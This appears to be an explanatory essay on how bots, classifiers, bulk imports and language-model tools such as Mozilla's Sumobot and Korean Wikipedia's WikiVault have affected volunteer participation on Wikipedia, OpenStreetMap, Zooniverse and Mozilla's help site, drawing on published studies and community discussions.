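Most of the tool-made rejections came from people using software such as Huggle, which shows an editor a series of suspicious changes and lets her reject each with a click. These tools augmented patrollers' work, making each patroller far more productive, but left newcomers worse off in some ways. When a new editor tried to discuss a revert on the article's talk page, as Wikipedia's customs recommend, people who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while Huggle users replied 7% of the time. Another 918 newcomers tried to discuss a revert with a bot, which could not reply. Halfaker, quoted in University of Minnesota's *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*, called this an "impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection".

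First-session reverts explain only part of the decline in newcomer retention. The share of desirable newcomers who were reverted in their first session rose by 12.1 percentage points between early 2006 and early 2007. If all of these additional newcomers left, and 25.6% of them would otherwise have stayed, the share staying would have fallen by about 3 points. It actually fell by 13.9 points. Deleted articles, warning messages and later reverts must account for some of the rest. Software also made only some of the reverts of desirable newcomers' edits, with none in 2006 and 40% by 2010.

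Halfaker and colleagues also blame changes that people made. In 2006 Jimmy Wales urged editors to put quality ahead of quantity, and the rules grew longer and harder for new editors to change. *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* repeated part of the analysis on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia and again found that rejection put newcomers off. Rejection therefore probably does harm whether or not a machine is involved, and Wikipedia's tools probably made it faster and more impersonal.

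### What a flag does to an editor's judgment

In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) tested whether ORES affects newcomers even though people make the final decision. They studied edits made to 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. RCFilters marks an edit only if its ORES score passes a cutoff, and they compared edits just above and just below it. These edits are nearly identical in quality, so a sudden jump in reverts at the cutoff must come from the mark.

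Within 48 hours, editors reverted about 6% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" cutoff and about 17% of those just above it. The rate rose from about 25% to 47% at the "likely damaging" cutoff and from about 73% to 80% at "very likely damaging", though bots also act at that last level on some editions, which makes the result harder to interpret. People made the decisions, but the programmers' choice of cutoff strongly influenced them.

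The marks also changed whose edits were reverted. Editors tend to distrust people who edit without an account and watch them more closely. A yellow mark raised the revert rate for these people from 13.5% to 19.2%, and for people with accounts from 4.6% to 14.3%. The gap narrowed even though the ORES models overestimated the damage done by people without accounts. In a later summary, *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis explains that the marks probably drew patrollers' attention to damage by registered users that they would otherwise have missed. A follow-up by Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu replicated much of the study and found that the effect may depend on the language community.

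The result for beginners was less encouraging. Most committed editors soon create a user page, a sort of profile, so registered editors without one are usually new. A yellow mark raised their revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1%, compared with a rise from 4% to 7.4% for editors with a user page.

Some of these extra reverts removed real damage. To look for unfair ones, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid the revert. Marks slightly reduced that share for people without accounts, from 3.08% to 2.81% of reverts at the "likely damaging" cutoff, and made no detectable difference for editors without a user page. But if the number of reverts triples and the share of mistaken ones stays the same, the number of mistakes triples too. A mistaken revert is also corrected only if a third editor notices it. The study did not track whether the newcomers stayed.

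### Citizen science and the easy images

In citizen science, volunteers help researchers collect or sort data, and classifiers have taken over the easy cases there as well. Galaxy Zoo, which began in July 2007, asked the public to sort photographs of galaxies by shape. More than 150,000 people made over 50 million classifications in the first year, and the project grew into Zooniverse, a website that now hosts many other projects. Scientists run these projects and decide which images volunteers see, whereas Wikipedia's editors govern their own project.

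In *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, Beck and colleagues (2018) replayed the votes from a later round of Galaxy Zoo to test a system that divided the work between volunteers and a classifier. The system stopped showing a galaxy once the volunteers' votes were clear enough, and used those galaxies to train the classifier. The classifier then sorted the galaxies it could handle with confidence and left the rest to people. The combined system worked at least eight times as fast as the original project, and its answers matched the original ones 93.1% of the time.

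Volunteers have since begun to train the classifier. In 2024, 9,976 of them spent a month sorting images from the Euclid space telescope to train a model called Zoobot. The model then described 380,000 galaxies, about 0.4% of the number that Euclid should eventually photograph in similar detail, according to the European Space Agency's *Euclid opens data treasure trove, offers glimpse of deep fields* (2025). That implies about 95 million galaxies in all. If each one needed 40 human classifications, volunteers working at the pace of Galaxy Zoo's first year would take about 76 years. The model is doing work that volunteers could not realistically have finished, so it has displaced few of them, if any.

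The outcome is less clear where volunteers could do the whole job. Many wildlife projects use automatic cameras that take a picture whenever something moves. Wind in the grass often triggers them, and removing the resulting empty pictures appears to help volunteers. Willi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Identifying animal species in camera trap images using deep learning and citizen science* that adding a classifier to a live project cut human effort by 43% with no loss of accuracy.

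Automating routine tasks may lead volunteers to contribute less. *This Image Intentionally Left Blank* (Bowyer and colleagues, 2015) studied Snapshot Serengeti, a Zooniverse project in which people identify animals in pictures from Tanzania, and found that volunteers kept going for longer when more of the pictures were empty. One plausible reason is that a lion is more exciting after twenty pictures of grass. An empty picture also takes only a second to deal with, so it gives people a rest between harder ones.

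If that is right, automating a dull task can reduce the time volunteers give a project, even though nobody would have named the task as a reason for joining. On Wikipedia, ClueBot NG has the opposite effect on the mixture because it removes blatant vandalism and leaves patrollers to look through mostly harmless edits.

Scientists may still benefit when a classifier leads volunteers to spend less time on a project. Suppose a volunteer looks at 50 pictures in an evening, of which 30 are empty, and identifies 20 animals. If a classifier removes the empty pictures and she now stops after 25, she identifies 25 animals, five more than before. That is a success if the project's aim is to count animals, but a project that needs volunteers to return the next day might put some of the empty pictures back.

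## Articles and data made in bulk by machines

Some programs supply material to a project, whereas ClueBot NG and Zoobot sort what others have supplied. Programs used census data to add more than 30,000 articles about American towns to English Wikipedia. Researchers use the term "seeding" for filling a project with automatically made or imported content before people contribute, or in place of their contributions. Founders seed a project because few people want to join an empty one, and most attempts to start an online community fail. Seeding is much older than language models, so its effects on volunteers are easier to trace.

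### A stub to improve, or a page already full

Wikipedia's editors call a very short article a stub. The case for seeding Wikipedia with stubs is that they encourage people to improve them. Someone who would never start an article about her town may notice that the stub gives the wrong mayor, fix it, and come back a week later to add the history of the bridge. In Benkler's terms, seeding creates small tasks for people with little time.

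The argument against seeding is that it leaves beginners without small tasks. The program has already added the town's population and location, which are the easiest facts to add. Only proofreading and harder work remain, and nobody feels the page is theirs.

Research by Aaltonen and Seiler on Wikipedia supports the case for seeding. Stanford GSB's *For Wikipedia's Army of Volunteer Editors, Content Begets Content* explains that longer articles grew faster because more people edited them, while the average editor contributed no more than before. The articles also improved as they grew, judging by their references. But Aaltonen and Seiler observed articles that had grown for ordinary reasons. For example, an earthquake lengthens the article on a city and attracts new editors to it, even if the extra length attracts nobody.

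To rule this out, Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2019), in *Externalities in Knowledge Production*, lengthened randomly chosen articles. They started with the French, German, Italian and Dutch pages about 60 medium-sized Spanish cities, 240 pages in all. In August 2014 they added about 2,000 characters and a picture to half of them, mostly by translating from Spanish and English Wikipedia. One editor deleted every Dutch addition within 24 hours, which left 180 pages to study.

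For two years, slightly more people edited the lengthened pages, but most only adjusted the new text. By the third year the difference had gone. After four years, the lengthened pages were still longer by about the 2,000 characters the researchers had added, so the extra text had neither attracted many further additions nor discouraged them. A typical page in the study had about one human editor every three months, and adding two paragraphs to a page in an established encyclopedia probably does little to change that. By contrast, in August 2016 a single editor added about 81,000 characters to the French page on Córdoba, almost half as much as the researchers had added to 90 pages together.

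Seeding may matter more when a project is new. Solomon and Wash (2012), in *Bootstrapping Wikis*, gave each of 96 students a separate wiki about university courses and asked them to spend at least 20 minutes adding to it. Some wikis had only a title, while others had facts about courses, opinions about courses, or empty headings. The blank wiki drew the most writing, an average of 19.7 sentences against 10.0 for the other versions, although Solomon and Wash had expected it to draw the least. Even empty headings led students to write less, perhaps because they felt like a form to fill in.

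The students earned course credit and worked alone, and those with seeded pages may have spent some of their 20 minutes reading. So the experiment is better evidence about a first visit than about whether anyone returns. Seeding also had a benefit, because students tended to contribute the kind of content they saw. A founder who wants facts can therefore raise their proportion by supplying some.

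### The American roads on OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers draw and correct. Its contributors have long argued about imports of existing data. Frederik Ramm (2017), in *Scientific paper on "Information Seeding"*, described one group that feared imports would stunt local communities and another that expected imports to start them. He thought most people favoured filling the map quickly.

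OpenStreetMap's largest American import came from TIGER, the US Census Bureau's road data. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, volunteers began loading it in 2005 but had to delete the results in November 2006 because the data were faulty. They completed a second import in 2007.

Abhishek Nagaraj (2021), in *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities*, used an error in that import to measure its effect on volunteers. About 60% of US counties received a complete census map, while the rest received versions with gaps. He studied 3,093 counties, leaving out Massachusetts because it had better data from its state government.

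Comparing well-seeded places with poorly seeded ones usually proves little, because volunteers tend to import data where they are already active or where they have given up hope of finding local mappers. Here, the oversight decided which counties got the complete map. If it was more or less random, as Nagaraj argues, the two groups of counties would have developed alike without it, and any later difference between them comes from the amount of seeding.

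Nagaraj followed more than 350 million contributions by over 577,000 people. Counties with the complete map had significantly fewer later contributions than counties with gaps, and their contributors were less active. Their maps also tended to be worse in the long run.

A county with all its roads in place needs less drawing, but that alone doesn't explain the drop in contributions, because the well-seeded counties also lost their head start in quality. It seems that too few people stayed to update the map. Nagaraj's explanation is that people come to feel ownership of streets, and responsibility for them, only if they drew them themselves.

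Charts of the data from 2014 are consistent with this. Mappers in the counties with gaps added a burst of cycleways and those in the other counties did not, although the census had supplied few cycleways to either group of counties. People who came to fill in missing roads may have gone on to map other things. But a few enthusiasts could also have produced a single burst, so this is weak evidence.

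Seeding helped densely populated urban areas, and it did not discourage the more committed contributors. Cities have more people who might take up mapping and, once the streets are on the map, more left to add, such as shops and footpaths. Committed mappers already feel that the map is partly theirs. The losses therefore fell on more casual contributors outside the big cities, and a project's next committed contributors come from its casual ones.

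Every county in the study received some census data, so Nagaraj's estimate compares more seeding with less. It cannot show that OpenStreetMap would have done better starting with an empty map of the United States, and he found that access to basic knowledge generally encourages people to add more. Nagaraj's earlier working paper therefore suggested only that managers might hold back some of their data, so that members can create part of it themselves.

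Some mappers rejected the findings. One from Arizona objected that counties are a poor unit of comparison, since neighbouring ones can have 4.3 million and 228,000 inhabitants. These differences would bias the estimate only if the oversight was related to county size. They are a better reason not to apply the average result everywhere, and the opposite result in cities supports this.

His other objection was that an unfinished map is of little use while it waits for volunteers. At the pace mappers were revising the imported data in the late 2010s, they would have needed another 31.7 years to touch every point in it. Drawing it all by hand would presumably have taken longer, but the import still left them with decades of checking at that pace. Mappers complained that it included residential streets in rural Texas where there was nothing on the ground.

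Witt, Loos and Zipf's study of large imports in the Netherlands and India seems to contradict Nagaraj. GIScience Heidelberg's *Analysing the Impact of Large Data Imports in OpenStreetMap* reports that the number of active contributors rose during most of the imports. Much of this rise may be the people doing the importing, since the researchers counted accounts created for that purpose. They also looked only at the period in which about 80% of the data arrived. Most participants made their first contribution during an import, and these newcomers were less likely to continue afterwards than people who had been mapping before it. An import can therefore attract many people who don't keep contributing, which is compatible with what happened in the United States.

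The American counties are good evidence that bulk content can displace volunteers, if displacement is measured against what would otherwise have happened. Most of the displaced people never became regular mappers, so their absence went unnoticed.

### Encyclopedias that bots wrote

Some language editions of Wikipedia went much further than OpenStreetMap. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish editor, began using bots in 2011 after four years of editing by hand. His program, Lsjbot, writes about subjects that already have databases, mainly living things and geographical features such as rivers and mountains. Johansson writes sentences with gaps in them, and the program fills the gaps from the database row for each species or place. For example, a row with a beetle's name, its family and the year of its discovery becomes a short article stating those facts. Lsjbot doesn't use a language model, so it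 cannot invent facts, but it repeats any errors in the database and adds no information of its own.

Lsjbot produced up to about 10,000 articles a day. It had made 2.7 million by 2014 and 9.5 million by January 2019, about two-thirds of them in Cebuano, a Philippine language that is the mother tongue of Johansson's wife. He also ran it on the Swedish edition and the one in Waray, another Philippine language.

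When Swedish Wikipedia reached a million articles in June 2013, Lsjbot had written 454,000 of them. Critics called the bot's articles thin and impersonal. Johansson answered that human editors were mainly young, white men who wrote about what interested them, so a bot at least covered the rest of the world. This is a fair point about which subjects an encyclopedia covers, but it does not settle whether a beetle needs its own page when the page has only three facts, or who will correct the page when the beetle's classification changes.

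Swedish Wikipedia had enough human editors to debate the bot, and Johansson said that opinion there gradually shifted against it. The bot no longer creates articles in Swedish. It also stopped creating them in Waray, because editors there could not reach a consensus on automatic creation.

The Cebuano edition became the second-largest Wikipedia, after the English one. By February 2020 the bot Lsjbot had made more than 24 million of the edition's 29.5 million edits. Only five of its 35 most active accounts belonged to people, and none of those five was in the top ten. During 2020 the bot was only maintaining existing articles.

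Millions of stubs had not drawn a large community to Cebuano Wikipedia, though many millions of people speak the language. This is evidence against the idea that stubs recruit editors by themselves. It is weaker evidence that the stubs drove people away, because nobody knows how many Cebuano speakers would have edited a small encyclopedia without them. Many speakers may look things up in English instead.

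Volapük Wikipedia was a more direct test of the hope. Volapük is an invented nineteenth-century language with perhaps 200 speakers, on an optimistic estimate. In 2007 Sérgio Meira used a bot to copy facts about towns into translated templates, an idea he took from the articles on American towns in English Wikipedia. He said he wanted to interest new people in learning the language and contributing. The edition grew from about 5,000 articles in June to more than 110,000 in November, passing the Arabic, Korean and Danish editions.

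Editors from other languages accused Meira of sacrificing quality to quantity. A proposal to close the edition failed on 6 November 2007. The next day Meira introduced a ranking of Wikipedias by the length of their articles on a fixed list of important subjects. A bot that writes about French villages cannot easily raise an edition's score in this ranking. A second proposal, to delete all the bot's articles and move the rest to a test site, failed in January 2008.

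The publicity spread word of the language but did not produce many editors. In December 2026 the edition had 47 active contributors, with one to three very active in a typical month. Editors had deleted most of the bot's articles by 2022, but about 59,000 remained, or some 1,250 for each active contributor to look after. By a similar count, English Wikipedia has about 25 articles per active contributor. Volapük has so few speakers that its Wikipedia could hardly have gained a large community under any policy, so its shortage of editors is weak evidence about the effects of seeding.

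### Translations that nobody could check

Johansson and Meira at least chose their sentences and knew what the programs would write. Free machine translation let people fill an edition in a language they could not read, but with WikiVault, the Korean tool, experienced editors run and check the translation themselves.

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them contributed to Greenlandic Wikipedia in two decades. People who did not speak the language published almost all of the edition's articles. They first used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. The edition's only active administrator, Kenneth Wehr, had studied the language and spent his time finding and deleting these texts. He concluded that the project had no community to sustain it and might harm the language. Wikimedia agreed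 to close it and move anything worth keeping to its incubator for new editions.

Other small editions have a similar problem. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences. Only a few people made these estimates, but they could read the languages or examined the pages one by one instead of relying on an automatic count.

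The "doom spiral" of the title is a feedback loop in the training of language models. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and a small language may have little other text online, so the next model learns bad Greenlandic or Inuktitut from bad translations there. Someone then uses that model to write more articles, which become training text as well. Readers of a large edition would notice and correct the mistakes, but in a very small one an error may go uncorrected for years because so few readers know the language well enough to spot it.

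Machine translation displaced few Greenlandic editors because the encyclopedia had hardly any. It damaged the encyclopedia and its chances of recruiting speakers, who would have opened it and found their language mangled. Closing the encyclopedia also removed a place where a future group of volunteers could have started, although they could still start in the incubator.

### Mozilla's Japanese translators

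Volunteers in many countries translate the help pages of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Unlike Greenlandic Wikipedia, the Japanese team was established and had a longtime leader, who used the name marsf. On 22 October 2025, Mozilla switched on Sumobot, a program that translated help pages and approved its own translations, according to Linuxiac's *AI Controversy Forces End of Mozilla’s Japanese SUMO Community*.

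Within weeks marsf, who led the team, resigned. The forum post *Japanese Mozilla volunteer translation team disbands as AI translation destroyed their work* reproduces the resignation notice. In it, marsf complained that Sumobot had overwritten more than 300 Japanese articles, ignored the team's translation guidelines, and changed the live site without the team's agreement. marsf also objected that when the English original of a page changed, the bot approved its own Japanese update after 72 hours, which was too soon for the team to train newcomers on the work. The notice also forbade Mozilla to train AI on marsf's past translations and asked it to remove them from any existing training data.

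According to the notice, other Japanese contributors could continue if they wished, so the confirmed loss is one person, though that person had organised the work of the others. Headlines overstated this by announcing the end of the Japanese community.

Mozilla's next community call, on 19 November, was about translation, which volunteers discussed in the thread for *Community call* (2025). An Italian volunteer called Michele found the bot's translations of new articles quite accurate, but he complained that its updates undid choices he had made deliberately. In one article, the bot deleted a link he had added from the technical term "tenant" to an explanation for beginners.

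Michele had also recently found and trained two new translators. He wrote that they lost interest because Sumobot translated every new or changed article within seconds, and he asked whether they were supposed to become the bot's proofreaders. The Italian pages were complete, but only he was looking after them. In this case the machine's output put off the people who might have succeeded him, even though it was good. This is one volunteer's account of two people, but it fits marsf's complaint about training and Nagaraj's finding that more complete maps put off less committed mappers.

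Other volunteers were less opposed. One accepted machine translation for every page as long as the English originals were good, and another asked Mozilla to add minority languages. A third disliked the bot but understood why Mozilla wanted it, since it could provide help in many more languages than volunteers could. The bot does not displace any volunteers in languages that have no translators.

Mozilla did not let teams opt out. Volunteers had seven days to edit, approve or reject a machine translation, though one thought they needed two weeks. Another proposed that active teams get seven days to translate a page themselves, with the bot translating it only if they had not. That would have left work for beginners while delaying translations only briefly, much as Nagaraj had suggested holding back some of the data. A Mozilla staff member thanked the volunteers for their suggestions, said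 that Mozilla was listening, and promised a form for submitting them.

Volunteers on Swedish Wikipedia could stop Lsjbot by changing their minds about it. Mozilla owned the site its translators worked on and made the decision about the bot there, so translators who disagreed could argue, correct the bot's text or leave.

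## Language models in the hands of experienced editors

WikiVault is a translation tool for Korean Wikipedia that uses a language model. An editor designed it, other editors tested it, and the community later limited how much anyone could use it, whereas Mozilla's Japanese translators could not switch Sumobot off. Song and colleagues followed WikiVault from its launch on 1 May 2025 until 23 February 2026.

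Korean editors wanted help because there are so few of them. One told the researchers that Korean Wikipedia had about a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Long-time editors also had less time as they reached their thirties and forties. Sources in Korean are fairly scarce, so translating from English is one of the main ways to add articles. By late 2024 editors were discussing AI bots on the edition's main forum, but somebody would have to pay for the model. Wikimedia Korea, the association that supports the edition, agreed to fund a translation tool.

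### From English markup to a Korean article

Editors write Wikipedia pages in wikitext, which mixes prose with codes for links, citations and templates, such as the box of facts beside a biography. General translation programs often damage these codes. A template may also have a different name on Korean Wikipedia, or not exist there.

WikiVault deals with the codes before and after it translates. An editor chooses an English article, or part of one, and can add instructions. The program tidies the English wikitext and finds the Korean counterparts of its links and templates. The language model then translates the text into the plain, non-honorific style that Korean Wikipedia uses. Next, the program repairs the Korean wikitext, though its designer deliberately left some broken templates in place because an editor may need to create the missing ones. The editor sees the two versions side by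 side with a preview of the finished page, corrects the Korean and publishes it. A notice warns that she must review the translation herself.

WikiVault can also draft articles that English Wikipedia lacks. It searches Google for sources, writes a short text from them and adds citations. One editor tried this for *gochujang-jjigae*, a Korean stew, but the program had relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia does not accept, so the editor had to restart the search for sources. Few people used the drafting function, and 99.3% of the new articles that editors made with WikiVault from July 2025 onwards were translations.

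The developers worried that people would create articles quickly and leave others to clean them up, so editors have to find the tool in their preferences and switch it on. The developers did not consult the wider community before the tool was ready to try. One participant said that just mentioning AI would have started a long, exhausting argument, and that they could take the tool down if people disliked it.

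### What 55 editors produced

Wikipedia's software tags every edit made with WikiVault, so researchers can trace what happened to the text afterwards, but it does not tag text pasted in from a chatbot. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) describes a proposal to use tags to disclose AI's part in contributions to Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and other media.

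Song and colleagues combined the tagged edits with interviews of ten of the tool's users. One interviewee later joined the research team but did not analyse their own interview. The table compares WikiVault's output with that of the whole edition.

| | Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who edited | 49,080 | 55 | 0.1% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
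| Text added, in bytes | 814 million | 220 million | 27.0% |

An average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, including markup and citations, compared with about 400 for an average edit without it. About 20 people used the tool in a typical month, creating an average of roughly 37 new articles each. Nearly 80% of users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried it, so the tool mostly raised the output of experienced editors.

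Song and colleagues also report that pages edited with WikiVault received 36.6% of all pageviews. This figure counts every view of any page on which someone used WikiVault, even if the tool added one paragraph to a long and popular article, so it does not measure how much of what people read was written by the tool. The total they used, 8.8 million views in almost ten months, also looks too low for a whole language edition.

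Some of the output was work that nobody would otherwise have done. One editor used WikiVault to translate an article they had meant to tackle for two decades. Another enjoyed translating by hand because it made them think harder about the context, but used WikiVault when tired and was happy with the result. These editors could keep the enjoyment of the work (Benkler's *H*) because the tool was optional. Mozilla's Italian trainees could not choose, since Sumobot translated each page before they could start.

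Song and colleagues reported no loss of volunteers, but they did not compare Korean editor numbers with those of a similar edition to look for one. They found that editors kept producing articles with no English counterpart at about the same rate as before, so there is no sign that translation crowded out original Korean writing. However, few people used WikiVault, and this finding might not hold if hundreds adopted it.

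### The work after publication

To see whether WikiVault made work for others, Song and colleagues formed 1,767 pairs of articles, each with one that editors had changed using the tool and one that nobody had used it on. The two articles in a pair were created in the same month, and either both or neither had an English version. They also had similar topics, length, readership and editing in the four weeks before the WikiVault edit. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed.

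In an ordinary week, people edited about 1% to 3% of these articles. In the week after the WikiVault edit, the chance that somebody edited an article rose by 8.2 percentage points compared with its match. The difference shrank to 3.1 points in the second week and 1.9 in the third, and by the fourth it was no longer statistically significant. People were also more likely to remove text during those three weeks.

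New WikiVault articles had no earlier history to compare, so the researchers matched 4,360 of them with articles that other editors had created in the same week on the same broad topic. Both articles in each pair had an English counterpart. The WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely to lose some text in the week of their creation and 2 points more likely the week after. They did not receive more edits overall in the following weeks.

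These counts include changes by the person who used the tool, so they don't show how much of the work other volunteers did. An editor who publishes a rough translation and trims it the next day would produce the same pattern. New articles may also have lost text more often simply because they were longer.

At first, WikiVault's new articles were 68% longer than the articles they were matched with, and after twelve weeks they were still 65% longer. Editors may have kept the text because it was good, or they may not have looked at it closely. If editors didn't check it, readers were unlikely to do so for them, because by weeks eleven and twelve these articles had about half as many views as their matches, though this estimate is imprecise.

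### The backlog and the daily limit

The people who used WikiVault disagreed about how much checking a translation needed. One, a newcomer, compared the English article with both WikiVault's version and Google Translate's before deciding what to change. Another usually published immediately and added the review to a personal list for later. A third saw little need for extensive review because the tool's Korean read much like their own.

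Korean Wikipedia already had a category for unreviewed translations, and editors held events to work through it. They expected WikiVault to add to the backlog, but not by so much. One administrator said that 3,366 articles remained in the category.

WikiVault added about 25 new articles a day on average. If ten volunteers each reviewed one a day, the existing backlog would still grow by 15 articles a day. Benkler's third condition for peer production, that combining and checking contributions must take little effort, was therefore under strain even though experienced people had made most of the contributions.

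Editors first tried to increase their review capacity by giving unreviewed WikiVault translations their own category and forming a team to check them. When the backlog persisted, one editor proposed a daily limit on translations for each user, partly for fear that someone would otherwise propose banning AI altogether. The proposal also let administrators restrict people who abused the tool. After a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit on 23 February 2026. The study's data end that day, so the study does not cover the limit's effect on the backlog.

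Reviewing a translation involved checking its neutrality and its names as well as its Korean. For instance, English Wikipedia sometimes calls an athlete one of the world's best if a source says so, but one administrator considered this a breach of neutrality on Korean Wikipedia. The same administrator changed Central Asian names that had reached English through Russian, and noticed more colleagues treating the English edition's style as the correct one after WikiVault arrived. Other editors worried that Korean Wikipedia would become a copy of the English one.

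Several editors responded by doing work the tool could not do. One travelled to the old cities of Gongju and Buyeo to take photographs and gather material, and the community organised a writing event on local subjects. Another thought reviewers now expected the best articles to contain something found only on Korean Wikipedia. These examples support the view that volunteers move to other tasks when a machine takes over one of theirs. But the researchers interviewed only people who had used WikiVault, so they would not have heard from a translator who disliked it and left.

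### Why veterans gain more than newcomers

Wikipedia's software let Korean newcomers switch on WikiVault, but few did. One reason is that people learned of it mainly through the forum, meetings and other editors. Another is that users must know what a good article looks like. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) explored this requirement in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewing 16 people who had used language models to edit, 11 in conversation and five by email. Participants had made between about ten and about 159,000 edits.

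Experienced editors mostly gave the model limited jobs they could check. One used it to find faults in the code for a graph, and another had it simplify medical and legal text before editing articles on those subjects. A third pasted in a list and asked for it in another format, which used to require a script. An editor with 20 years' experience said fewer people now had to fix his edits, and he took this as a sign that they had improved. That is better evidence of quality than his own opinion of the text, but nobody counted the corrections.

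Newcomers more often relied on a model for knowledge they lacked, and some benefited. A participant who had to pay for transport to the library used AI to learn about a subject before deciding whether to go. Another, who was not a native English speaker, used ChatGPT to proofread his English.

The trouble came when participants had to judge the output. They complained that models wrote in a promotional tone, cited commercial junk or invented sources. The veteran could quickly tell which suggestions Wikipedia would allow, but he thought a new user would "just accept, accept, accept the edit". One newcomer said that even after several readings he could not tell which parts of a text belonged in an article until another editor pointed out what was wrong.

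Other editors therefore treated the two groups differently. As soon as one person posted a draft, he got a message saying that it looked machine-made and that Wikipedia did not want such material. A colleague told a veteran that his or her copyediting was the best the colleague had ever seen, and the veteran told the researchers that ChatGPT had done it. Experienced editors who rewrote the output heavily usually escaped notice, although one was furious after a false accusation.

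Zhou and colleagues describe a "paradox of participation", in which language models make it easier to start contributing but newcomers need more judgment to do so. Newcomers used to begin with small jobs such as correcting grammar, and learned the rules from other editors' reactions. With a model, they can begin with a complete article, but they must then check it against rules they have not learned.

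This problem predates language models. The newcomer who drafted Donna Strickland's biography in 2018 also began with a complete article, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many newcomers might do so without AI. Their study cannot show how common this is with or without AI, and it excluded people who had chosen not to use a model.

A Korean newcomer's experience suggests that teaching can help. His mentor noticed mistakes in an article the newcomer had translated and recommended WikiVault, which handled the wikitext. The newcomer said that without the tool he might have "dropped out" while trying to learn the technical conventions. He compared three versions of each translation, so he checked his work more carefully than some of the veterans did.

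The larger risk to volunteers may be long-term. Song and colleagues point out that WikiVault depends on people who learned to judge articles by writing and translating them, and that the tool may replace some of that practice. If so, Korean Wikipedia could produce more content each year while training fewer people to review it. The tool is too new for researchers to test this yet.

### Summaries that editors stopped

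The Wikimedia Foundation planned for the shortage of reviewers in its AI strategy of April 2025. Albon and Zia promised features that remove technical barriers for volunteers, and the strategy gives priority to moderation, translation and help for newcomers. According to Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors*, the Foundation considered continuing to use AI only incidentally, but decided that this would leave editors overloaded as convincing machine-written text became easier to produce. It prefers open-source models, or models whose weights anyone can download, and The Decoder reported that it had no plans for now to develop its own.

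The strategy's warning that new content could overwhelm the people who check it fits what happened on Korean Wikipedia. But the Foundation soon misjudged what editors would accept. In June 2025 it announced a two-week trial of machine-written summaries that would appear at the top of articles and simplify the existing text. One editor predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers", according to The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia pauses AI-generated summary experiment after editor backlash*. The Desk's *Wikipedia pauses test of AI-generated article summaries* (2025) reported that volunteers also feared their contributions would lose value if AI tools took control. The Foundation paused the trial within days.

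WikiVault's developers consulted the public less before launch than the Foundation did before its trial, so consultation alone does not explain why only WikiVault survived. WikiVault came from a fellow editor, affected only those who switched it on, and left a person to decide what to publish. The summaries would have shown readers machine-written text above the editors' own. Editors' ability to stop the trial also shows that they, unlike Mozilla's volunteers, still had a say in how AI entered Wikipedia.

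### Prompts and tasks for newcomers

The Foundation has had fewer problems with tools that leave the writing to people. Reference Check asks newcomers to add a citation before they publish new text. In a 2024 trial, people who saw the prompt were 2.2 times as likely to publish new text that included a reference and was not reverted within 48 hours, according to *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*. The tool reached English Wikipedia in February 2026 and is now on every edition, as Wikipedia's *Tech news* (2026) announced.

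Tone Check uses a machine-learning model to spot promotional wording. An analysis of English Wikipedia cited in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Product Analytics* found such wording in 56% of the edits in which newer volunteers added content. Editors reverted 22% of those edits.

The Wikimedia Foundation began testing Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions in September 2025. In the first two weeks, the prompt appeared in 125 of 1,377 published edits that added content, or 9%, according to the Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators*. People dismissed at least one prompt in 57% of those 125 edits. Editors reverted a somewhat smaller share of them than of comparable edits without the prompt, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. The prompt did not seem to discourage people from editing, since 66.7% finished their edits, compared with 68.3% in the comparison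 group. The Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* had set a 20% drop as the threshold for pausing.

Paste Check, which asks people whether they wrote the text they are pasting, had less certain results. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Paste Check* reports that editors reverted 8.6% of the edits where the prompt appeared and 10.5% of similar edits without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On mobile phones the revert rate rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. The prompt may have saved reviewers some work, but it did not detectably help Wikipedia keep its newcomers, since 6% of contributors in each group returned one to two weeks later and made an edit that nobody reverted.

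Revise Tone does more to create tasks for beginners. It uses the tone model to find doubtful passages in existing articles and invites newcomers to rewrite them. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Update and Restart Revise Tone Experiment*, the Foundation had to restart the trial in March 2026 with different rules about which tasks each group saw, because newcomers were doing best with an easier task, adding links. In the new trial, on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese editions, newcomers offered Revise Tone completed tasks 38.7% more often than those offered the usual copyediting task. The Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* reports no drop in the quality of their edits.

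The Foundation made the feature available to everyone on those four editions in July 2026. Its announcement included no figures on whether the newcomers who completed more tasks also stayed longer.

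## Machine-written text on Wikipedia and the rules against it

The Foundation's prompts for newcomers leave the writing to people. But since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone has been able to generate a complete article and paste it into Wikipedia. English Wikipedia's editors first removed such text case by case, and in March 2026 they banned it.

### How much new text is machine-written

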